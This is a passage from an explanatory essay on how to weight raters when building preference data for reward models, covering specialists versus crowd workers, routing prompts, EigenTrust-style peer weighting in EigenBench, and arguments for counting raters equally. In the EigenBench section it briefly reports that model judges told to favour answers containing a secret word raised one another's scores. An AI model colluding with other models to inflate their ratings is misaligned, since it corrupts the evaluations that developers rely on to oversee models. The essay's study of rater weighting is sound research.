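Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to raters who had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Topical weights would make this worse, because each estimate would rely only on a rater's judgements in one topic. In MultiPref, where four people judged each comparison, raters averaged about 184 judgements each, or 18 per topic if a developer divided them equally among ten topics.

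### Specialists and crowd workers on the same answers

The argument for topical weights depends on specialists judging differently from other people. MultiPref allows a direct comparison because two crowd workers and two screened specialists judged every pair of answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two specialists. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because excluding the pairs that divided either group leaves the easier ones.

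The difference was about as common when the two answers came from closely matched models as when one model was much stronger. Jha also tested three models as raters, and all of them agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the specialists, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who replaces a mixed panel with one of these models may therefore lose some of what the specialists contributed.

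*ClinAlign* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine. Physicians relabelled 7,034 comparisons from public datasets, with three physicians judging each. They agreed with one another more than with the original labels, as one would expect if physicians notice things that other raters miss.

The gap between specialists and others can also close. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges and lay readers compared passages written by humans and by AI. The experts preferred the human writing 38.7 percentage points more often than the lay readers did. After the researchers trained the models further on particular authors' books, the difference fell to 6.7 points, possibly because the training removed clichés that had made the AI writing recognizable. A rater's measured competence therefore depends on the answers in the test as well as the topic, so a weight based on older models'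 answers may be wrong for newer models.

None of these comparisons shows that the specialists were right, because there was no answer key. Agreement among specialists is a partial check. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, should agree on about 82% of items. In MultiPref, the two specialists disagreed on 50.1% of all pairs. Either they were right much less than 90% of the time, or many of the pairs had no single correct verdict.

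Specialists agree more when the question is narrow and factual. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians checked 5,763 steps of medical reasoning for errors and agreed on 84.7% of the steps. Both physicians saw the same machine-proposed labels, which probably raised the figure. When physicians in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) judged whether a clinical choice promoted a value, violated it or did neither, they agreed 59.0% of the time. The third option makes agreement harder, but the gap remains after correcting for chance.

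Psychiatrists did much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 AI answers to prompts the researchers had written about mental health problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 and was worst on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they gave coherent but incompatible reasons for their scores. One approach put safety first, for example, while another put more emphasis on keeping the person engaged.

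Log-odds weights don't help with a disagreement like this, because the p in the formula is the chance of being correct, and the specialists disagree about what counts as correct. If a developer tested them against an answer key written by one psychiatrist, the specialists who shared that psychiatrist's philosophy would get the largest weights.

Some disagreement is easier to fix. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) used experts in general topics, mathematics and 30 academic subjects. The share of unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75% after the experts received a clearer definition of a major error. Before concluding that specialists are unreliable, a developer should check whether they all understood the task the same way.

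### Sending each prompt to a specialist

A developer can route each prompt to raters who know its topic instead of having a mixed panel judge every prompt and weighting the ratings. In the example of one specialist and four generalists, the specialist alone is right 90% of the time and the weighted panel 90.4%, so routing is nearly as accurate and saves the generalists' pay. Three such specialists deciding by majority would be right 97% of the time if their errors were independent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that people without specialist knowledge can't easily judge some prompts, and routing suits these too.

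Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used routing to build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. The raters agreed very closely, but only after the team had removed outlying judgements and comparisons with large disagreements.

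The effect on trained models is less clear. A reward model trained on the general comparisons alone scored 69.7% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Adding the nearly 14,000 science and code comparisons raised this to 73.7%, but the gain could have come from more data or more varied prompts.

More surprisingly, on JudgeBench's coding questions, a reward model trained only on the software engineers' judgements scored 54.8%, below the 59.5% of one trained only on general comparisons and the 66.7% of one trained only on science and mathematics. With just 42 questions, these scores differ by only a few answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instructions were responsible, because they asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark measures only correctness. Even well-chosen specialists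 can produce a poor training signal if their instructions ask them to judge by different criteria from the ones the developer cares about.

A cleaner experiment would train one model on specialists' judgements and another on crowd workers' judgements of the same comparisons. MultiPref already contains both sets of judgements.

Cost limits how far a developer can take routing. The ten physicians who judged answers for *ProMedical* (2026) spent about 30 minutes on each comparison. At the $250 an hour that *Multimodal RewardBench* offered its experts, one comparison would cost $125. The same money would buy half an hour from about 17 people at $15 an hour, the median wage that data workers in the United States reported. If each of the 17 is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 90% of the time, the same as the specialist. At 55% each, the majority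 is right only 66% of the time. Specialists are therefore worth their price mainly on topics where non-specialists do little better than guess or tend to make the same mistake.

Routing to one person also limits accuracy to that of the best individual, while combining several people's advice can do better, as *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) points out. The paper's method begins with one rule for combining everyone's advice. It then tries dividing the problems by some feature, such as a patient's condition, and keeps the division if separate rules for the two parts would give better results. The boundaries between topics then fall where the experts' competence changes, so nobody has to choose the categories in advance. But the method learns from outcomes, such as whether a treatment worked, and preference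 data rarely includes them.

How topics are divided can also matter when the raters are models. Gehrmann compared GPT-4o, now an old model, with CometKiwi, a much smaller model built to judge translations, on picking the translation that people had rated higher. On translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 80%. On translations from Chinese into English, CometKiwi was right only 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. A developer who treated Chinese translation as one topic would send everything to GPT-4o, which averages 78.5% over the two directions. Sending each direction to the better judge would raise the average to 81.5%.

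## The case for letting raters' judgements of one another set the weights

Testing raters on a topic requires an answer key, and many questions people ask chatbots, such as how to comfort a grieving friend, don't have one. Even on factual topics, a developer may not have the money to assemble a key. One alternative is to get the weights from the raters' judgements of one another. Each rater's weight depends on how highly the others judge that rater, and judgements from raters with larger weights count for more, which is PageRank's rule applied to raters instead of pages.

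### Trust between strangers

Most of these proposals build on a method from file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers, some of whom supplied fakes or viruses. In 2003, *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) proposed giving every computer on the network a trust score based on its history.

Each computer counts its satisfactory downloads from every other computer and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It treats negative totals as zero, then divides each total by the sum of them all, so that the trust it places in others adds up to one. The rows for all the computers make up the trust matrix. To learn about a stranger, a computer can ask the computers it has dealt with and weight each reply by its trust in whoever gives it. It can then ask their contacts, and so on. After enough rounds, every computer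 arrives at the same list of scores, t, and each score satisfies

tⱼ = t₁c₁ⱼ + t₂c₂ⱼ + … + tₙcₙⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the trust that computer i places in computer j. Mathematicians call a list that a matrix reproduces in this way an eigenvector, which gave EigenTrust its name.

Dividing by the sum stops anyone from boosting a friend with a huge rating, but it loses information. A zero can mean bad experience or none at all, and equal shares for two computers don't show whether both are excellent or both mediocre. A newcomer starts with zero and might never get the chance to earn trust, so Kamvar and colleagues included a 10% chance of downloading from a computer with no trust. A developer who adds a new rater to a panel would need a similar provision.

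The full version adds teleportation as Haveliwala's equation does. The seeds are a few computers known to be trustworthy, such as those of the network's designers. However, each computer gets one score for everything, even though the simulated computers shared files from only some of 20 content categories.

In one set of simulations, Kamvar and colleagues started with 63 honest computers, three of them seeds, and added malicious ones until these made up 70% of the network. Only around 10% of downloads were fakes, and about 5% would have been fakes even without malicious computers, because honest users make mistakes.

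EigenTrust assumes that whoever supplies genuine files also reports honestly on others. Those reports are well founded, because a user who opens a file usually finds out whether it is genuine. A rater who reads two answers about warfarin may have no comparable way to find out which is correct, so a trust matrix built from raters' judgements rests much more on opinion.

### When a majority recognizes its experts

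Before learning of EigenTrust, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied the same calculation to people in *Eigenmorality* (2014). He suggests that a source is trustworthy if many trustworthy sources consider it trustworthy "on the same topic or on closely related topics". The calculation resolves the apparent circularity of this definition as PageRank does.

Aaronson had in mind disputes such as climate change, where he believes the public broadly knows who the experts are and the experts agree, but political decisions go against their view. A small group of specialists can get more weight than their numbers alone would give them if enough people outside the group trust them on the subject, as the doctor did on the panel of five.

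The calculation can simply find the largest group of people who believe each other, a possibility one of Aaronson's readers raised. In Aaronson's own example, people earn a morality score by being kind to others with high scores. If 98% of people are kind to one another and cruel to the remaining 2%, who are cruel to them in return, the calculation rates the 98% as almost perfectly good and the 2% as almost perfectly evil.

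EigenTrust's version is milder because every row of its matrix sums to one. If two groups trust only their own members, trust stays within each group, so a group with 2% of the raters keeps 2% of the weight, though it still loses every vote. But if all the seeds belong to the small group, it ends up with all the weight, however rare the jumps are, because no link leads out of it. When raters split into camps like this, the choice of seeds determines which camp wins. Raters' judgements of one another are most useful when some trust crosses between the camps, as it did when the other four named the doctor.

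### From comparisons to scores

*EigenBench* applies EigenTrust to language models to measure qualities, such as kindness, on which reasonable judges may disagree. Its inputs are a set of models that both answer and judge, a set of prompts, and a written list of values called a constitution. The main experiments used eight models, about 1,000 prompts from an online discussion forum, and around 30,000 comparisons for each constitution.

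Two models answer the same prompt without seeing the constitution. A judge model, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, then comments on each one separately and either picks the one that fits the constitution better or declares a tie. In an example from the *EigenBench* slides, the prompt asked how humans will become extinct. Claude 4 Sonnet preferred Grok 4's casual answer to DeepSeek v3's mocking one because Grok 4's showed more compassion.

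The judge also compares the answers in the opposite order, and EigenBench records a tie if the judge picks a different answer the second time. This precaution is especially important for judges such as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that picked whichever answer came first on 42% of pairs, and on 24% when it commented on each answer beforehand.

The next step is to fit a version of the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons. Each model gets a list of numbers describing its answers, and each judge gets a list showing how much attention it pays to each quality. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives model j's score in judge i's eyes, so two judges can read the same constitution differently. The strength sᵢⱼ is e raised to the power of that score. Without ties, which EigenBench handles with an extra term, the trust matrix is

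Tᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ / (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₙ)

This is the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best if it compared all the models' answers. The final scores are the eigenvector of T, as in EigenTrust. EigenBench displays them on the Elo scale used in chess, with an average score set to 1500.

### An example with three models

Suppose models X, Y and Z judge one another's answers, and the fit produces this trust matrix:

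| Judge | Trust in X | Trust in Y | Trust in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If every judge counts equally, each model's score is the average of its column, which is 0.467 for X, 0.367 for Y and 0.167 for Z. The second round uses these scores as the judges' weights. X's score falls to 0.467 × 0.3 + 0.367 × 0.3 + 0.167 × 0.8, or about 0.38, while Y's rises to 0.43 and Z's to 0.18. After a few more rounds the scores settle at 0.391 for X, 0.427 for Y and 0.182 for Z, or 1528, 1543 and 1395 on the Elo scale.

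X wins the plain average because Z strongly favours it. But X and Y both rate Z's answers poorly, so the weighted average gives Z's preference less weight, and Y wins.

Y's lead also depends on its judgement of itself. If the calculation leaves out the models' trust in themselves and rescales each row, X wins with 0.42 to Y's 0.33. Self-judgements matter less in a larger group, but some researchers exclude them anyway. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) scores each model by the plain average of the ratings it gets from the others. Aaronson concedes that choosing between variants like these takes judgement from outside the calculation.

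### The premise behind the weights

Discounting Z's opinion makes sense only if models with worse answers are also worse judges. EigenBench states as a key premise that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also better at judging whether other models' behaviour does. It qualifies this in a footnote, saying that kind models are probably better at judging kindness, but plainspoken models may be no better at judging plainspokenness.

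*Notes on EigenBench*, a reader's commentary, gives another possible exception. An excessively compliant model might exaggerate how compliant other models are, while a sophisticated model could recognize excessive compliance without being overly compliant itself. For topical weights, the premise would be that models that write better medical answers also judge medical answers better. This is more plausible but still needs testing.

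Other methods avoid this premise by weighting a model by how it judges instead of how it answers. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* gives less influence to a judge whose choices only weakly follow the scores fitted to everyone's judgements. ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard built on EigenBench, bases the trust given to a judge on the judge's agreement with the whole pool's ranking.

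But these methods, like OpinionRank, underrate the reliability of a judge who is right when most others are wrong. The first assumes that judges' errors are independent after accounting for each judge's reliability. According to ValueArena's documentation, "systematic agreement across the pool still shows up as 'truth'". EigenBench is vulnerable to the same problem, and in one of its experiments, models told to favour answers containing a secret word raised one another's scores.

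### Ranking models on science questions without the answers

The best evidence for EigenBench comes from GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that have known correct answers. Fifteen models answered the questions, and whenever two models chose different options, a judge model picked one of the two without seeing the correct answer.

The resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of about 0.77 with the ranking by accuracy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random orderings average 0. It put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. Five of the 12 mistakes involved Kimi K2, which was third in accuracy at 75.8% but came eighth. Grok 3 Mini, the most accurate model at 84.0%, came third, while the model that came first had an accuracy of 72.9%. The four least accurate models were in the correct places. Peer judgement was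 therefore good at separating strong models from weak ones and less good at ordering the strong ones.

A judge in this test presumably tended to prefer the option it would have chosen, so a model did well if others agreed with it. Agreement is a good sign of correctness on GPQA because each question has three wrong options, and two models that are both wrong often choose different ones. When raters compare only two answers, any two who are wrong have made the same choice. The GPQA result may therefore overstate how well the method would work on ordinary preference data.

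The scores are also too close together to make good weights. The top-ranked model scored 0.0758 and the bottom one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.0481. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 30.8% of the questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%, but its judgements counted 63% as much as the top model's. Log-odds weighting would give almost no weight to a rater barely better than chance. The kindness scores were only slightly more spread out, with the highest-scoring of the eight models counting about twice as much as the lowest.

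With weights this similar, the eigenvector probably gives nearly the same ranking as a plain average of the judges. EigenBench compares its GPQA ranking with random orderings, which are easy to beat. A comparison with the plain average would show whether weighting judges by their standing had helped.

### Seven human judges

Kindness can't be scored against correct answers, so EigenBench compared the models' judgements with those of seven people, including some of the researchers. Each person compared answers from the eight models on about 50 prompts, using eight criteria. The researchers calculated how each person and each model divided its trust among the eight models, then measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences between their shares. A distance of 0.31 means that one judge would have to move about 16% of its trust to match the other.

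The average distance between a person and a model was 0.3130, compared with 0.3133 between two people. EigenBench concludes that models can approximate human judgements about as closely as people approximate each other's.

The figure for people is too low because the formula includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those zeros the average is 0.366, so the people differed from one another more than they differed from the models. This could favour the models, or it could simply mean that their views were in the middle. If people disagree in different directions, a judge with middling views is closer to each of them than they are to one another. The estimates for people also came from fewer comparisons, so they contain more random error, which makes people look further apart.

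The models' judgements of one another were at least more informative than their self-descriptions. When the researchers asked the models to rate their own kindness, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score and Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest of the eight. The other models' judgements helped put Claude third and Grok sixth.

### Human judgements as seeds

An appendix to EigenBench adds people to the calculation through teleportation, and this is the nearest existing counterpart to a topical seed set. A person judges the models' answers but isn't judged in return. Let h be the list showing how that person divides their trust among the models, and let p be the chance of a jump. With one person, the scores satisfy

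t = (1 − p)tT + ph

where t and h are written as rows. At p = 0 only the models' judgements count, and at p = 1 the scores are simply the person's own. With several people, each has their own list and their own chance of a jump.

Suppose X, Y and Z answer medical questions, and a doctor compares their answers and gives X 0.6 of her trust, Y 0.3 and Z 0.1. With p = 0.25, the scores become 0.436 for X, 0.401 for Y and 0.163 for Z. X overtakes Y, although three-quarters of the trust at every step comes from the models.

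These jumps depend on how good the doctor thinks the answers are, whereas Haveliwala chose seeds by subject. The calculation doesn't check her judgement. A developer with an answer key for some medical questions could first test several doctors and give the more accurate ones a larger share of p.

EigenBench tried this variant with six models and two people across a range of p values. Without any jumps, the models' scores generally fell between those the two people would have given. The experiment covered only kindness, so it didn't test whether specialists improve the weights on their own subjects.

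### Separate seeds for each topic

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of model raters that uses different human seeds for different topics. ValueArena includes jumps but spreads them equally over all the judges. The software package *SlopRank* runs PageRank on models' ratings of one another and can analyse categories such as reasoning and coding separately, but its documentation describes no human seeds.

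The closest precedent comes from web search. TrustRank, an algorithm for fighting spam, spreads trust along links from "seeds", reputable sites chosen by human experts. In 2006, Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, divided the seeds by topic, calculated trust separately for each topic and combined the results. Their best version reduced spam among top-ranked sites by 43.1% compared with TrustRank. Spam reflects a site's quality as well as its subject, so this result is slightly better evidence for topical seeds than experiments that measured only relevance. But the seeds came from topic directories, which Wu and colleagues warned could contain spam.

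They also found that when all seeds are pooled and count equally, the topics with the most seeds dominate the overall score. A developer with 90 trusted doctors and 10 trusted tax advisers would get a general ranking that was 90% medical. Adding up the topic scores instead gives each topic the same influence.

A developer could build the missing version by running EigenBench on medical prompts with doctors as the seeds, then on tax prompts with tax advisers. Each run would have its own trust matrix, so respect earned on medicine wouldn't carry over to tax the way it does in Haveliwala's method. The kind of prompt already affects EigenBench's results. Under the same kindness constitution, Grok 4 came fourth of five models on forum questions but second on prompts that volunteers wrote for AI assistants.

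Separate runs for each topic need more data. In EigenBench's largest experiment, with 37 models, the gap between scores from two separate samples was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Dividing the same comparisons among 16 topics would therefore make the gap about four times as large for each topic. Each extra comparison by models takes only five model calls. If one specialist per topic judged 50 prompts, as the seven people did, 16 topics would need only 800 human comparisons. On topics with an answer key, the developer could then check whether the specialists' seeds had moved weight towards the more accurate raters.

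## The case for counting every rater equally

Many preference judgements express what a person wants, and nobody is more competent than anyone else at having preferences. If one rater likes blunt answers and another likes gentle ones, neither has made a mistake, so there is no accuracy to measure. Developers can't find a better judge between them by testing raters or asking them to judge one another, and have no reason to count one more than the other.

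Measuring competence in matters of taste can give absurd results. Suppose the answer key for a test of tone reflects its writers' taste, and a rater with different taste matches it 30% of the time. Her log-odds weight is −0.85, so the developer would treat her liking an answer as a reason to reject it. A negative weight makes sense for a rater who is usually wrong about drugs, but this rater is telling the developer what she wants.

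Another argument for equal weights is statistical, since poorly estimated weights can do more harm than good. The argument from preferences would still apply even if developers could measure competence perfectly.

### Three roles for a rater

How far the argument reaches depends on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension model, raters judge as the designers would if the designers had time. OpenAI's researchers described an early system, InstructGPT, as aligned to their own preferences, and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Weighting raters by how well they imitate the designers is justified on this model because the designers could overrule any rater.

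On the evidence model, raters give the designers information they lack. If that information is a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, the case for competence weights is strong. It could also be what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Some raters may be unusually good at predicting other people's views, but Coyne thinks the default should be to sample the community proportionally, as a poll does. If 30% of people find the joke offensive, a panel on which 30% of raters say so is accurate, and giving those raters less weight would make it less accurate.

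In the authority model, the developer defers to raters as a representative "mini-legislature". Weighting them by competence would be like giving extra votes to citizens who pass an exam, and it would undermine the group's claim to represent everyone else. Coyne would use this model to decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. He thinks the decision to decline needs democratic input, even though there is a fact about who won.

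Some of these roles can be combined. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to be right and partly because jurors are chosen at random. But authority and extension are incompatible. If a developer claims to defer to the public but removes raters who disagree with its staff, it keeps control while appearing to hand over responsibility.

Equal counting therefore has its best case when raters are voting or standing in for a community. Many prompts also ask about facts, though.

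### Whether to stop a blood thinner

Suppose someone takes a blood thinner because atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, puts them at risk of a stroke. The drug gives them nosebleeds that sometimes need treatment, and they ask a chatbot whether to stop taking it. Answer A advises staying on the drug, while answer B advises asking their doctor to take them off it.

A doctor can judge how much stopping a blood thinner would raise the risk of a stroke, how much bleeding it would prevent, and whether another drug would work. But medical training doesn't determine how much bleeding is worth putting up with to avoid a stroke.

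In *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, Okumura, Inoue and colleagues (2015) had 152 patients and 164 physicians choose between hypothetical treatments with different risks. The patients' choices implied that a disabling stroke was 16 times as important as a clinically relevant non-major bleed, while the physicians' choices implied that it was 2.7 times as important.

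That difference can reverse the advice. Suppose stopping the drug raises the yearly risk of a disabling stroke by 1 percentage point and lowers the risk of a non-major bleed by 5 points. By the patients' ratio, the extra stroke risk counts for 16 and the avoided bleeding for 5, so continuing (A) is better. By the physicians' ratio, the stroke risk counts for only 2.7 against the same 5, so stopping (B) is better, even though the two groups agree on every risk. If the developer gave physicians more weight because they know more medicine, the reward model could learn to favor stopping for patients who would, on average, rather continue.

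Some of the researchers worked for Janssen and Bayer, which sell a blood thinner and might welcome evidence that patients will tolerate bleeding. But patients and physicians also differ over other treatments. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies and found that patients were generally willing to accept more side effects, or less benefit, than physicians were. But in *Preferences for Renal Cell Carcinoma Pharmacological Treatment*, a study of kidney cancer, oncologists would accept a 4.2% increase in the risk of serious side effects for an extra month of survival, and patients only 3.0%. A developer therefore can't correct for doctors' values with one fixed adjustment.

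Doctors might still know what their patients want, even if they would choose differently themselves. *Mind the gap* (Tentori, Pighin et al., 2018) tested this with 10 urologists and 20 men recently diagnosed with prostate cancer. The urologists, who had already advised these men on treatment, estimated how much each man cared about eight aspects of it, such as its duration and the risk of permanent erectile dysfunction. Ten architects made the same estimates, knowing only each patient's age and diagnosis. The average correlation with the patients' own answers was 0.33 for the urologists and 0.29 for the architects.

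The study was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for the urologists. But both groups scored far below 0.8, the minimum earlier researchers had proposed for letting one person judge on another's behalf.

Other patients can't decide for this one either. An equal vote among patients shows what most of them would choose, but the person asking may be in the minority. Both patients and doctors might prefer a third answer to A and B, one that explained both risks and asked which worried the user more. But raters can only choose that answer if the developer includes it in the comparison.

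### Who loses influence when weights follow tests

Weighting by credentials reduces the influence of any group with proportionally few credentialed members. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 20 belong to a minority group and 20 are specialists, but only two are both. If specialists count five times, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 16%. If only specialists count, it falls to 10%.

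This could make the judgements worse as well as less representative. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, reports that academic and clinical experts often overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities will understand a simplified text. The intended readers are better judges of that, but their answers would count as wrong on a test written by the experts. Coyne similarly argues that people exposed to harm may notice it before outsiders do.

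Weights can also favour minority groups. For subjects like hate speech, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests giving higher quality scores to raters who are more sensitive or who belong to a minority group. The effect of a weight depends on what the developer counts as quality.

A minority view can also lower a rater's score without the developer noticing. Suppose 60% of the questions on a medical test are factual and the other 40% depend on values. One rater gets 90% of the factual questions right but agrees with the answer key on only 20% of the rest, so she scores 62% and gets a log-odds weight of 0.49. Another gets 75% of the factual questions right and agrees with the key on 80% of the rest, so he scores 77% and gets a weight of 1.21. His weight is more than twice hers, although she knows more medicine.

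The psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues show how a principled standard can look like error. One gave 92% of the chatbot answers a 2 out of 5 for how well they handled the limits of AI, because she wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4. Counting the two equally would give those answers an average of 3, which reflects neither standard.

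Estimating competence from agreement, as OpinionRank does, can also penalise dissent. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the careless or dishonest raters. In a survey of 207 crowd workers, none of the methods classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone. On ratings of AI safety by 123 people, two helped, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters.

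The methods went wrong because they were based on the assumption that bad raters answer at random. Most bad raters looked much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. If that answer was also the most common one, they agreed with other raters more often than honest dissenters did. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using these methods to remove fewer than 5% of raters.

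### Disagreement that follows background

Different groups of raters disagree in consistent directions, which would be hard to explain if disagreement came only from carelessness. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of AI answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, in a study that included attention checks. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

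These differences carried over into trained models. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. All the prompts were about gender, which probably made the differences larger than they would be on ordinary requests. But culture also affects ratings in general datasets such as PRISM, according to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026).

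Background is still a poor guide to any one person's views. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of judgements about harm, 24 demographic and psychological predictors together explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings. In the study by Ali and colleagues, people within each group also disagreed a lot, so a developer can't capture what conservatives and liberals think by recruiting one of each.

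### Separate questions for fact and value

Supporters of competence weights can accept most of this argument, split the rater's task as Coyne recommends, and apply the weights only to questions of fact. For the blood thinner, a developer could ask doctors which answers describe the risks correctly, weighting each doctor's judgment by their tested accuracy. The developer could then drop the incorrect answers and ask patients, with one vote each, which of the remaining answers they prefer. This would prevent patients from voting false statements into the training data without giving doctors extra say over how to trade bleeding against strokes.

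This works only if raters can judge each question independently. Jafari and colleagues asked psychiatrists to rate the severity of a possible harm separately from its likelihood, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91. The severe harms may have been the likely ones, or the psychiatrists may have based both scores on one overall impression. The raters in the study by Ali and colleagues were better at making distinctions, or at least more willing to make them. They judged 21% of the answers they found emotionally aware to be toxic as well.

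Some questions mix fact and value in a single word. Whether a side effect is "serious" depends on what it does to the body and on what the patient needs to be able to do. Coyne also concedes that with separate ratings, the developer must still decide how much each counts in the final score. He suggests asking whether that decision, too, should be made by the designers, by people with relevant knowledge or by representatives of the public.

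### Checking raters against themselves

A developer can also look for poor raters without deciding which values are correct. *ARTICLE* (2024) proposes judging raters by their self-consistency. This method keeps people with unusual but stable views, whom a comparison with the majority might remove.

Some raters are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. When raters in PluriHarms scored the harmfulness of two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, their scores differed by more than 30 points about one time in six. Counting such ratings equally gives full weight to answers that may not express a preference.

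Removing inconsistent raters, however, reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular group, but it would favour stricter judgements. Part of the gap might come from how consistency is measured, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

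A consistency test would also pass someone who calls every prompt harmless without reading it. Fleisig and colleagues found this kind of fixed answering among the bad raters they could identify. The test also can't detect when two people consistently mean different things by "helpful", such as informative and comforting. It is most useful for finding ratings that don't reflect a stable view, and a developer can use it for that and still give everyone else one vote.

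### Equal counting is also a choice

The standard way of fitting a reward model, which Liu and colleagues describe, counts every comparison equally, so a rater who judges 900 comparisons has nine times the influence of one who judges 100. To count raters equally, the developer would have to divide the penalty for each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater judged.

Whoever recruits the raters can also determine the result, even when every rater has one vote. Suppose 80% of patients and 30% of doctors prefer the answer that advises staying on the blood thinner. That answer wins with 65% of the votes on a panel of 70 patients and 30 doctors, but loses with 45% on a panel of 30 patients and 70 doctors.

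When a panel of raters doesn't match a chatbot's users, counting every user equally requires weighting the raters unequally, for reasons unrelated to their competence. For example, if a group makes up 20% of users but only 5% of raters, each of its raters needs a weight of 4, and every other rater a weight of 0.84, to restore the users' proportions.

The developer must also decide what to do with the minority's votes. If four raters prefer A and one prefers B, a majority vote records only a win for A, whereas keeping all five ratings preserves the disagreement. Ali and colleagues trained models both ways and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The full dataset had about three ratings per answer, so some of the gain may have come from having more data.

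Even a perfectly representative panel has to represent a particular population. For the blood thinner question, that population could be people taking the drug, everyone with atrial fibrillation, or everyone who uses the chatbot, and these groups may want different answers.

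## Whether competence varies enough by topic to need separate weights

Even on questions of fact, badly estimated weights can give worse results than equal weights. Separate weights for each topic are the hardest to estimate, and they help only if raters' accuracy differs between topics by more than the error in measuring it.

### One test of 200 questions or ten tests of 20

Suppose a developer can test each rater on at most 200 questions with known answers. For a rater who gets 75% right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so their true accuracy is probably between 69% and 81%. If the developer divides the same questions equally among ten topics, the margin on each topic grows to 19 points, and a score of 75% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 94%. The log-odds weight for that topic could then be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.75, compared with 0.80 to 1.45 for a single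 overall weight.

Small tests also make some generalists look like specialists. If 100 generalists are each right 65% of the time on every topic, and each takes ten tests of 20 questions, about 12 of the 1,000 scores will be 90% or higher by luck. A developer who set weights directly from those scores would give these raters more than three times the weight they should have on those topics.

Using one overall score also introduces error, because it ignores real differences between topics. For a rater who averages 75%, the two kinds of error are about equal when the rater's accuracy on the ten topics has a standard deviation of 9 points. The specialist who is right 90% of the time on medicine and 60% on tax is 15 points from the average on both, so separate weights are worthwhile. A single score works better for a rater whose accuracy stays between 70% and 80% on every topic.

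A developer can also pull each topic score towards the rater's overall score, much as Raj pulled each rater's correction towards the group average. If a rater's accuracy typically varies by 5 points between topics, a score from 20 questions should make up only about a fifth of the topic estimate, with the overall score making up the rest. A rater who scores 90% on medicine and 75% overall would get an estimate of 78% for medicine. This avoids most of the damage from small tests, but when topics differ this little, it also leaves the topical weights close to the overall weight.

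### Cooke's weights and the plain average

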